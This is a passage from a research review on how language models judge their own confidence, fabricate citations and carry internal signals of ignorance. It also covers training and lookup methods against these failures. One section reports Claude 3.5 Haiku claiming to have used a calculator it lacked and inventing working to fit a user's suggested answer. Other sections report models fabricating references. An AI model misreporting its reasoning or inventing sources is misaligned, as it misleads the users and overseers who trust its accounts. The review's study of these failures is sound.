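The researchers tested this on GSM8K with base versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style of answer, they trained a small add-on to predict from the question alone how often the model would give each answer. This didn't require identifying the right answer. Calibration was better where these predictions were easier to learn, as the theory implies. The result is a correlation on one set of problems, so it doesn't prove that unpredictability caused the miscalibration.

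When post-trained models wrote out their working, they were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems. Calibration can suffer even without training on checkable answers. A version of Mistral 7B trained on preferences between answers was also badly calibrated, while a version trained only to imitate examples did better.

### Overconfidence on grade-school mathematics

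In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) also used GSM8K but found overconfidence instead of underconfidence. They tested five post-trained open models and measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The next table compares GSM8K with GSMHard, a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: ECE | GSMHard: accuracy | GSMHard: ECE |
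|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% | 0.166 | 35.0% | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5% | 0.218 | 25.8% | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65.0% | 0.304 | 32.0% | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 95.8% | 0.042 | 81.0% | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.8% | 0.062 | 70.1% | 0.298 |

For each model on each set, accuracy and calibration error sum to 95–100%. This suggests that the models' average confidence stayed near its maximum on both sets while their accuracy fell. Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error almost quadrupled because it got more answers wrong, not because it became more confident.

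GSM8K and GSMHard differ so much in difficulty that Llama could look better calibrated in mathematics than in trivia when tested on GSM8K, and worse when tested on GSMHard.

A correction that works on one set of problems can also fail on another. Ma and colleagues adjusted Llama 3.1 8B's confidence using GSM8K problems, which lowered its calibration error on GSMHard by 0.209. When they used GSMHard problems instead, its calibration error on GSM8K rose by 0.189, presumably because the adjustment lowered confidence too much for the easier problems.

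The overconfidence found by Ma and colleagues and the underconfidence found by Nakkiran and colleagues on GSM8K can both be real. Suppose a model attempts every problem ten times and gets each one right eight times. Its most common answer is then right on every problem, but only 80% of its attempts agree on it, so the model looks underconfident by 20 points. If the model gives the final answer in each attempt a probability of 99%, it looks overconfident by 19 points, because only 80% of those answers are right.

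The probability of the final answer is high because the model has already written its working. If the working ends with "12 + 30 =", 42 is almost certain to come next, even if the model should have multiplied the numbers. An early mistake can therefore lead to a confident wrong answer. This fits the idea that errors build up over several steps, although the comparison between GSM8K and GSMHard doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

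The rest of the working can help an evaluator predict errors. When Ma and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens, calibration error fell for every model on every set they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.166 to 0.053 on GSM8K and from 0.622 to 0.457 on GSMHard. Average probabilities tended to rise during solutions that ended correctly and fall during those that did not. On hard problems, however, this average still leaves the model very overconfident.

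### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on both recall and calculation. Their benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions, with 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning includes a question about where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
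- A mathematics question asks the model to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result. The digit is 4 and the answer is 85.
- Word lookup tests recall of exact words, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions are about things that the model could know only from direct access to them, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

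The first author wrote all the questions without using a language model. Each has four options, and the model must choose one and state a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice is correct. Each model answered the whole set three times. A volunteer also answered it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

The main measure is the Brier score. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. The researchers treated refusals and unreadable responses as random guesses at 25%, so a model couldn't improve its score by having them excluded.

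| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
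| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five models scored worse than random guessing at 25%, although all five got more than half the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst, despite being one of the newer models. Almost all its confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

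Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini got more answers right, while Claude gained more from varying its confidence between questions. If each had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143.

Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. This is the reverse of *Beyond Calibration*, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher calibration error in mathematics than in trivia. Difficulty could account for the reversal, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not match accuracy between categories either. The volunteer got 88% of the mathematics questions right but only 56% of the word lookups. (The volunteer's four category scores average 66%, which doesn't agree with the overall 70.5% in the table.)

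Word lookup results are harder to interpret because this category had the most refusals, largely from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text. Each refusal counts as a cautious guess at 25%, even though the model may have been able to give the correct word.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, which would be correct if they were only guessing. But they chose the right answer far more often than that, so they were underconfident. The researchers consider this safer than overconfidence.

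The result also raises doubts about how unknowable the questions are. A model that has never seen the kiosk could still do better than chance if one colour is common for kiosks or some options are unlikely. However, the volunteer scored only 28%, close to chance. A stricter test would choose the correct option at random from several equally plausible ones.

### Sound working on an impossible problem

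Checking the working can't reveal every mistake in mathematics. Suppose a model is asked how much Maya spent on notebooks that cost £3 each, but isn't told how many she bought. It might assume that she bought four and answer £12. The multiplication is correct, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested often behaved this way. AbstentionBench measures abstention, so it doesn't show how confident the models were in these answers.

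Rules might give a model an advantage in arithmetic, but a rule determines the answer only when the question supplies all the information the rule needs. An evaluator who uses only such questions can learn whether a model doubts its calculations, but not whether it notices when a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

### A fair comparison between the domains

Matching average accuracy would not be enough for a fair test. A model might always get the same 60 of 100 factual questions right and the other 40 wrong, but have a 60% chance of solving each of 100 arithmetic problems. Its average accuracy would be 60% in both domains.

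The ideal confidence before answering would be 100% or 0% for each factual question and 60% for every arithmetic problem. Calibration would be perfect in both cases, but the AUROC would be 1 for facts and 0.5 for arithmetic. A low AUROC before answering, like Claude Sonnet 4.6's in mathematics, can therefore mean that the outcome was hard to predict, not that the model judged its own abilities poorly.

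An evaluator could control for difficulty by having the model attempt each question 20 times. The final test would then include equal numbers of factual and arithmetic questions at each success rate, for example 50 of each kind at about 20%, 50% and 80%. To find enough questions at each rate, the evaluator could vary the number of digits in the arithmetic questions and how well known the subjects of the factual questions are.

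The evaluator would then ask the model for its confidence before and after new attempts at these questions. If calibration improved more for arithmetic than for facts, that would support the idea that checkable working helps. Repeating the test on the model's base version would show whether the difference arose in post-training. Grouping the arithmetic problems by number of steps would show whether longer calculations made the model more overconfident even when its success rate was the same.

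## Whether models carry internal signals of what they do not know

When a model summarises a paper that does not exist, it may lack any internal signal that distinguishes the invented paper from a real one, or it may have such a signal and answer anyway. If it lacks the signal, telling it to admit ignorance won't help much, and it needs outside information, such as a catalogue search. A developer could train a model that has the signal to act on it, or read the signal directly and warn the user.

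Some of the tests described earlier suggest that models carry a signal of what they don't know but don't always use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected almost every made-up term when Jung and Gonen asked whether it existed, but often explained the same kind of term when they asked what it meant. However, changing the question also changes what the model computes, so its answer to the first question doesn't show whether the signal was present when it answered the second. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the model.

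### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers build on them. Researchers can record the activations of any model whose parameters are public.

Researchers can look for a signal of ignorance by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They record activations for many questions, label each question by whether the model answered it correctly, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information that predicts errors. But the model may not use that information, and it may have nothing to do with ignorance. Suppose a model does well on questions about sport and badly on questions about law. Its activations will reflect the topic of each question, so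 a probe could predict many errors from the topic alone.

Another way is to find a direction in the activations:

Direction = average activations on unanswerable questions − average activations on answerable ones

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activations are (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones, the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new question with activations of (2.8, 4) scores 2.8 along this direction. With a threshold of 2, it would count as unanswerable.

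Probes and directions show only a correlation. Researchers test for a cause by steering, which means changing the activations along a direction while the model runs. If steering one way makes the model decline questions it would normally answer, and steering the other way makes it answer questions it would normally decline, the direction affects its behaviour.

Steering experiments can be misleading. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with a push in a random direction. Another problem is that a direction that produces refusals might control refusal itself without representing the model's lack of knowledge.

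### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used steering to study how models respond to unknown names. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

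They then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction and often corresponds to something a person can recognise. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups across all four kinds of name were in the middle layers.

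In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Features for unknown names were also more active than those for known names on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The songs are real, so these features respond to unfamiliar names whether or not what they name exists.

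The researchers steered the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model as it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name direction. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

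Ferrando and colleagues chose these features by how well they separated known names from unknown ones, without considering refusals. The effect of steering on refusals is therefore fairly good evidence that the model uses the signal. But the steering pushes were about twice the size of the activations they changed, so the resulting behaviour may not match how the model normally works.

The experiments also suggest how the signal might affect an answer. Some parts of a model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place in the text where the answer begins. Boosting the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names.

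The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base models, but the features they revealed also affected whether the assistants refused to answer. This suggests that a base model already learns to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training connects this signal to refusal.

The signal doesn't always affect the model's answer much. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular person or thing, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Steering changed this only slightly. So this small model, at least, can falsely claim to know something even when its activations contain a sign that the name is unfamiliar.

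A model might recognise a player's name and know his team and birthplace, but not know his date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that predicted wrong answers, leaving out questions the model refused. In Gemma 2B, an older model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

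### How Claude declines a question, and why it sometimes doesn't

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They could examine its activations because they work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They built a more interpretable copy of part of the model, made up of 30 million features, and traced how these features affected one another and the answer. They then tested the result by changing the features in the original model.

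One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. When the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about which sport he plays, outside the usual assistant chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked the same question in the chat format, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the default refusal, and the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays.

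Steering supported this account. Boosting the known-answer features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes made it give an uncertain response, such as "Underspecified". But boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although the results for Gemma might lead us to expect a refusal. Most of the interesting effects also required very strong steering, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

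The same mechanism can go wrong when a user asks for a reference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity with Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the model's refusal, although the model didn't have the fact it needed.

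This could explain why some invented references are harder for a model to recognise. GPT-4, for instance, kept attributing its invented textbook to the real authors Hillier and Lieberman. If familiar author names suppress refusals in GPT-4 as they do in Claude, GPT-4 should be more likely to accept a fake reference as real if it names Hillier and Lieberman than if it names Okafor and Lindqvist. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this in GPT-4's activations.

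The researchers chose these individual cases because their method worked on them. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The results show that the mechanism can cause a wrong attribution, but not how many wrong attributions it causes.

### A probe for invented references

Naboulsi looked for a signal in references that a model had written itself. He used the finished 8B version of Tülu 3, one of the models from his study of citation requests, and recorded its activations over the words of 4,587 citations. The scoring procedure had labelled 2,363 of these fabricated and 2,224 real.

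He trained one probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science, and another on some of the citations. He tested both on citations, using different questions for the second probe's training and test citations.

| Probe | AUROC on citations |
|---|---|
| Trained on true and false statements | 0.434 |
| Trained on citations | 0.886 |
| Trained to predict how readily the base model cites anything | 0.522 |

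The probe trained on true and false statements reached an AUROC of 0.947 on statements it hadn't seen, but was no better than chance on citations. Naboulsi also retrained it 20 times with shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and these versions scored between 0.398 and 0.625. The signal in this model's activations that distinguishes true statements from false ones doesn't seem to distinguish real references from invented ones.

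The probe trained on citations did much better. Naboulsi used the last probe in the table to check whether the citation probe was just detecting difficult questions, and concluded that it wasn't. The citation probe still scored 0.895 on obscure or non-existent sources alone.

The activations therefore contain a signal that separates most of the real references from the fabricated ones. Naboulsi avoids claiming that the model knows a citation is fake. He didn't steer the model, so the result doesn't show that the signal affects what it writes. The probe might also detect differences in subject, format or wording that correlate with fabrication. Its labels come from an imperfect scoring procedure, and the probe can learn to reproduce any systematic mistakes in them.

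Naboulsi averaged the activations over the whole citation, so the signal may appear only after the model has written part of it. Such a signal could help a program flag the reference afterwards, but it might come too late to stop the model from starting to invent one.

He had planned to use a 70B model but couldn't afford the computing power. He had to store even the 8B model's parameters at reduced precision, so the activations weren't exactly those that had produced the citations.

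### Signals that a question can't be answered

A user can also ask an unanswerable question that contains only familiar names. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied questions about a passage in the prompt. In one example, the passage describes what came before Early Gothic architecture, but the question is about what came after it. This task differs from closed-book use because the model only has to notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

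They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B with four sets of questions. For each set, they calculated a direction at every layer and at several positions just after the prompt, as described earlier. They added each direction to the activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the response "unanswerable". They then classified new questions with high scores along this direction as unanswerable.

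They compared this method with a trained classifier, a kind of probe. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each method detected when the training and test questions came from the same set.

| Model | Trained classifier | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4% | 81.9% |

On question sets outside the methods' training data, the classifier's results fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The classifier had probably learned details of its training set that didn't apply elsewhere. It still generalised better than the direction on one of the four sets, MuSiQue, by a measure that combines performance on answerable and unanswerable questions.

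The direction usually separated the two kinds of question in a new set, but the best threshold varied from set to set, so a developer would still need some labelled examples of users' questions to set the threshold.

The directions worked to some extent on questions that were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a lack of scientific consensus. This suggests that they capture something more general than a mismatch between a question and a passage.

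Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain 96% of the time, and removing it made them more likely to answer when the passage didn't contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues had already selected the direction for its ability to produce the word "unanswerable", so the 96% is weaker evidence than it seems. The direction's success at sorting new questions is better evidence that it also reflects whether a question has an answer.

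### Confidence read from inside the model

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tried to predict, without training a probe, whether a model would answer a question correctly. They asked the model whether it could answer the question accurately and told it to reply only "yes" or "no". Before the model wrote anything, they calculated the probability of "yes" from its activations at each layer and at each of the last few tokens of the prompt. They averaged these probabilities, giving the most weight to the last layer and token.

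In Llama 3.1 8B, tested on grade-school mathematics problems, the most informative point came before the last layer and the last token. The researchers still used the last token at the last layer, because finding the best point for each model would require labelled examples.

Chen and colleagues report that this method outperformed several others across factual and mathematical questions. But the gain from looking inside the model can be small. For Phi-3, the smallest of the three models, the average had an AUROC of 0.647 on trivia and 0.607 on science questions, compared with 0.649 and 0.613 for the last layer and token alone. On the mathematics problems, the last layer and token did little better than chance, at 0.533.

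*Future Confidence Distillation* compares models' internal signals with the confidence percentages they state. Kale trained probes on the five open models from the earlier comparison of facts and mathematics, using activations recorded just before each model stated its confidence. The table shows how much, on average, each model's best probe improved on the stated percentages. A negative change in ECE is an improvement.

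| Questions | ECE, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

The probes improved on stated confidence more for facts than for mathematics. This fits the idea that models have an unused signal about their factual knowledge, but the changes in expected calibration error (ECE) overstate the evidence for it. The probes learned from examples labelled right or wrong, while the stated percentages were not corrected. The training and test questions also had the same proportion of right answers, so the probes could lower their ECE just by learning that proportion.

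The AUROC scores avoid this problem and also show a larger gain on facts than on mathematics, though the probes were far from perfect. The probes' average AUROC rose from about 0.70 before the models answered to about 0.76 afterwards on facts, and from about 0.63 to about 0.67 on mathematics.

Kale then trained another predictor on the activations from before the answer. It learned to predict the confidence that the after-answer probe would give, rather than learning from right-or-wrong labels. Its AUROC was 0.731 for facts and 0.652 for mathematics, in both cases about halfway between the before-answer and after-answer probes. The activations before the answer therefore contained some useful information that the before-answer probe had missed. This predictor doesn't require the model to write an answer first, which would more than double the computation needed for an estimate.

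These predictors worked fairly well on new sets of questions from the domain they were trained in, but inconsistently when Kale tested them in a different domain. Like the failure of Naboulsi's probe, this is evidence against a single internal signal of correctness that works for every kind of answer.

Kale could train probes only on the open models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside researchers access to the activations of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so for these models Kale had only the stated percentages. Larger models may have stronger or weaker signals, or may make better use of them.

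### Calculations and what a model says about them

In arithmetic, a model can also give a false account of how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, although their method could have missed a calculation.

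When the prompt included an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand, the model worked backwards from it to an intermediate result, which it presented as part of its own working. When the user's answer was changed, the working changed to match. By contrast, the activations showed that the model did calculate the square root of 0.64.

If a model makes up reasoning steps to fit a suggested answer, checking that the steps agree with the answer may raise the model's confidence after answering without making the answer more likely to be right.

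For simple sums, Claude has features that act like entries in an addition table. One is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it makes an answer ending in 5 more likely. The same feature was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the previous year, 1959, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

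A model can therefore work out part of a reference without remembering the paper. If it does the same when inventing a reference, the year may match the volume number, and a reader who checks only that the two agree will find nothing wrong.

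## Improving recognition with prompts, training and lookups

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest way to make a model more careful, and often the only way available to an ordinary user. Developers can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer, and anyone can look a reference up instead of relying on the model. All of these methods have drawbacks, since a more cautious model will refuse some questions it could have answered, and a stricter checker will flag some real references as fake.

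### Instructions in the prompt

Telling a model that it can say it is unsure has the best supporting evidence. In Naboulsi's study, this cut the share of answers with a fabricated citation by roughly three-quarters when the source was obscure or didn't exist. Omar and colleagues tested a cautionary instruction that reduced hallucinations by about a third.

Neither result shows how many correct answers the instruction prevented. An evaluator could measure this by repeating the two-round test of known and unknown questions with the instruction added. The model in that example refused 120 of 200 unknown questions and 30 of 200 known ones. If the instruction raised these numbers to 160 and 60, it would prevent 40 answers that were probably wrong and 30 that were probably right.

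Kalai and colleagues found that stating a penalty for errors also makes models abstain more, but not enough. Their published scores combine errors with refusals, so they don't show how many of the refused questions a model could have answered.

Another option is to ask whether a source exists before asking what it found. No one seems to have published a measurement of this sequence. In Jung and Gonen's tests, which used separate questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected almost every made-up term when asked whether it existed, so asking this first might stop nearly all of them. It would help much less with made-up names, which the model often accepted even when asked directly. The real works it wrongly rejected would probably be mainly rare ones, which models tend to treat much like invented ones.

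### R-Tuning, which teaches refusal by example

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers whether or not it knows the facts in them. Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, change the examples to match what the model knows:

1. The developer has the model answer a set of questions that come with an answer key.
2. The developer separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
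3. Questions the model got right keep their answers. For the others, the developer replaces the answer with a refusal such as "I don't know".
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on both groups.

The groups depend on what a particular model knows, so the developer has to repeat the procedure for each new model. Zhang and colleagues report that the refusals carried over to kinds of question that were not in the training data. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the method to models that read retrieved documents, and cites the method's wide use as a reason for choosing it.

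Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to refuse only if all 256 were wrong. This is a lenient test of knowledge. A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly per attempt would get at least one answer right more than 99% of the time, so the training would teach it to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong.

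### TruthRL, which rewards refusals over errors

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with three possible rewards:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for a refusal
- −1 for a wrong answer

For each question, the model writes a group of responses. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals. The average reward is (1 − 5) / 8 = −0.5, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. With five correct answers and one wrong one, the average is +0.5, so the refusals become less likely.

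Training therefore encourages refusal whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. A one-point penalty for wrong answers sets the same 50% threshold in a test. A developer who wanted a 75% threshold could try a three-point penalty.

With a more common reward, a refusal scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, so training doesn't favour refusing over answering wrongly. Wei and colleagues also trained models this way, and Llama 3.1 8B almost stopped refusing.

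The next table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. The first two columns are percentages of all responses, and the remaining responses were refusals. The score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as in the AA-Omniscience index.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7 | 61.4 | −38.7 |
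| Qwen 2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | −42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 |

R-Tuning sharply reduced Qwen's errors but also more than halved its correct answers. TruthRL reduced correct answers much less. Llama's wrong answers fell by 32.6 percentage points and its correct ones by only 1.1, while Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points. These are net changes, so newly correct answers could have offset some that were lost to needless refusals.

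A model that refused every question would score zero, and only TruthRL scored higher on average. Even TruthRL scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where questions require several facts. Llama got 8.2% of these right and 16.0% wrong, and refused the rest.

In Wei and colleagues' headline result, Llama's hallucination rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4% after training. This result comes from one set of questions, which the model answered using retrieved documents. Its accuracy on that set also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, so training can improve both measures when the model has retrieved documents to use.

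### RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence

TruthRL teaches a model when to refuse, but not to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give both an answer and a confidence. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and it subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

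R = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At 80% confidence, a correct answer scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

One might worry that the model could exploit this by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. But that earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is

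p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

An answer with a 70% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.49 on average, and the model gets the highest average score by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its actual confidence in it.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score zero.

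Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering required two of the original paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of these from a third of the questions and both from another third, so uncertainty was often warranted. On new questions of this kind, the model trained with RLCR had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

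They then tested the models on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The table shows the averages.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers only, with a separate confidence classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
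| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier is the fairest comparison, because it had also learned from examples of right and wrong answers. RLCR separated right from wrong answers better than the classifier, and it didn't need a second large model. But RLCR's stated confidence was only moderately useful on unfamiliar questions. Stating 50% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21.

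RLCR doesn't reward refusals, so a developer who wants them has to set a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its answer. With an AUROC of 0.68, any threshold would either let many wrong answers through or withhold many correct ones.

Extra training can also reduce accuracy. For a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first had the model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, perhaps because the model had lost some of its earlier knowledge.

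These results come from tests that used questions with checkable answers, not invented references. Naboulsi's probe for true and false statements failed on citations, so a model that gets better at judging answers to trivia questions may not get better at recognising invented references.

### Finding a record and comparing the details

A lookup doesn't depend on what a model remembers. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that first splits a reference into its title, authors, year and identifiers. The program can look up an arXiv identifier directly if there is one. It then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex by title, and searches the web if they return nothing suitable.

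A record counts as a candidate only if its title is close enough to the one in the reference:

Similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

The number of edits between two titles is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. Two 60-character titles that differ by six edits are 90% similar.

A language model then compares the reference with the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10. The program converts the score into one of three labels.

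| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7.25 or more | Exact | The reference matches a real work, apart from differences in format |
| 1.25 to just under 7.25 | Minor | The work exists, but some details are wrong |
| Below 1.25 | Major | No real work matches |

In the terms used so far, a minor mismatch is a citation error and a major one is a fabrication. The invented paper by Okafor and Lindqvist should count as a major mismatch because no database has a similar title. If someone attached a real paper's identifier to it, the identifier would lead to a record with an unrelated title. CiteCheck sends such cases to a language model for a second check.

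The researchers chose the cutoffs by trying different values on 190 references. In the model's instructions, a score of 2 or 3 means a different paper or a heavily corrupted reference, but the cutoffs classify that score as minor. The line between garbled and invented references therefore depends partly on this tuning.

Khajavi and colleagues built their test from 982 real physics citations. They left 356 unchanged, introduced errors into 300 and replaced 326 with fabrications. On the 792 references not used for tuning, CiteCheck had an F1 score of 86.1 for exact matches, 81.7 for minor mismatches and 98.3 for major ones. F1 combines the share of a group that the program finds with the share of its labels for that group that are correct. The average of the three scores, or macro-F1, was 88.7.

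In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 68.7 when it classified the references from memory. This rose to 81.2 with web search, and to 82.9 when the prompt also included 27 worked examples.

The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate, but the F1 for fabrications limits it. If the test portion had the same mix as the whole set, it contained about 263 fabrications. A score of 98.3 then allows about nine mistakes, so CiteCheck called fewer than 2% of the real works fabricated. Most of its errors confused exact with minor.

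Some features of the test make these figures less certain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the fabrications under instructions to include invented names, and the results can be easy to spot, such as a paper on "the HelioTrace Method". Some of the supposedly correct references also have doubtful dates. One dates a preprint to 2009, although its arXiv identifier shows that it appeared in October 2001. Another preprint was posted in April 2008, but the test treats 2009 as its correct year and 2008 as a deliberate error.

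### How often checkers flag real references

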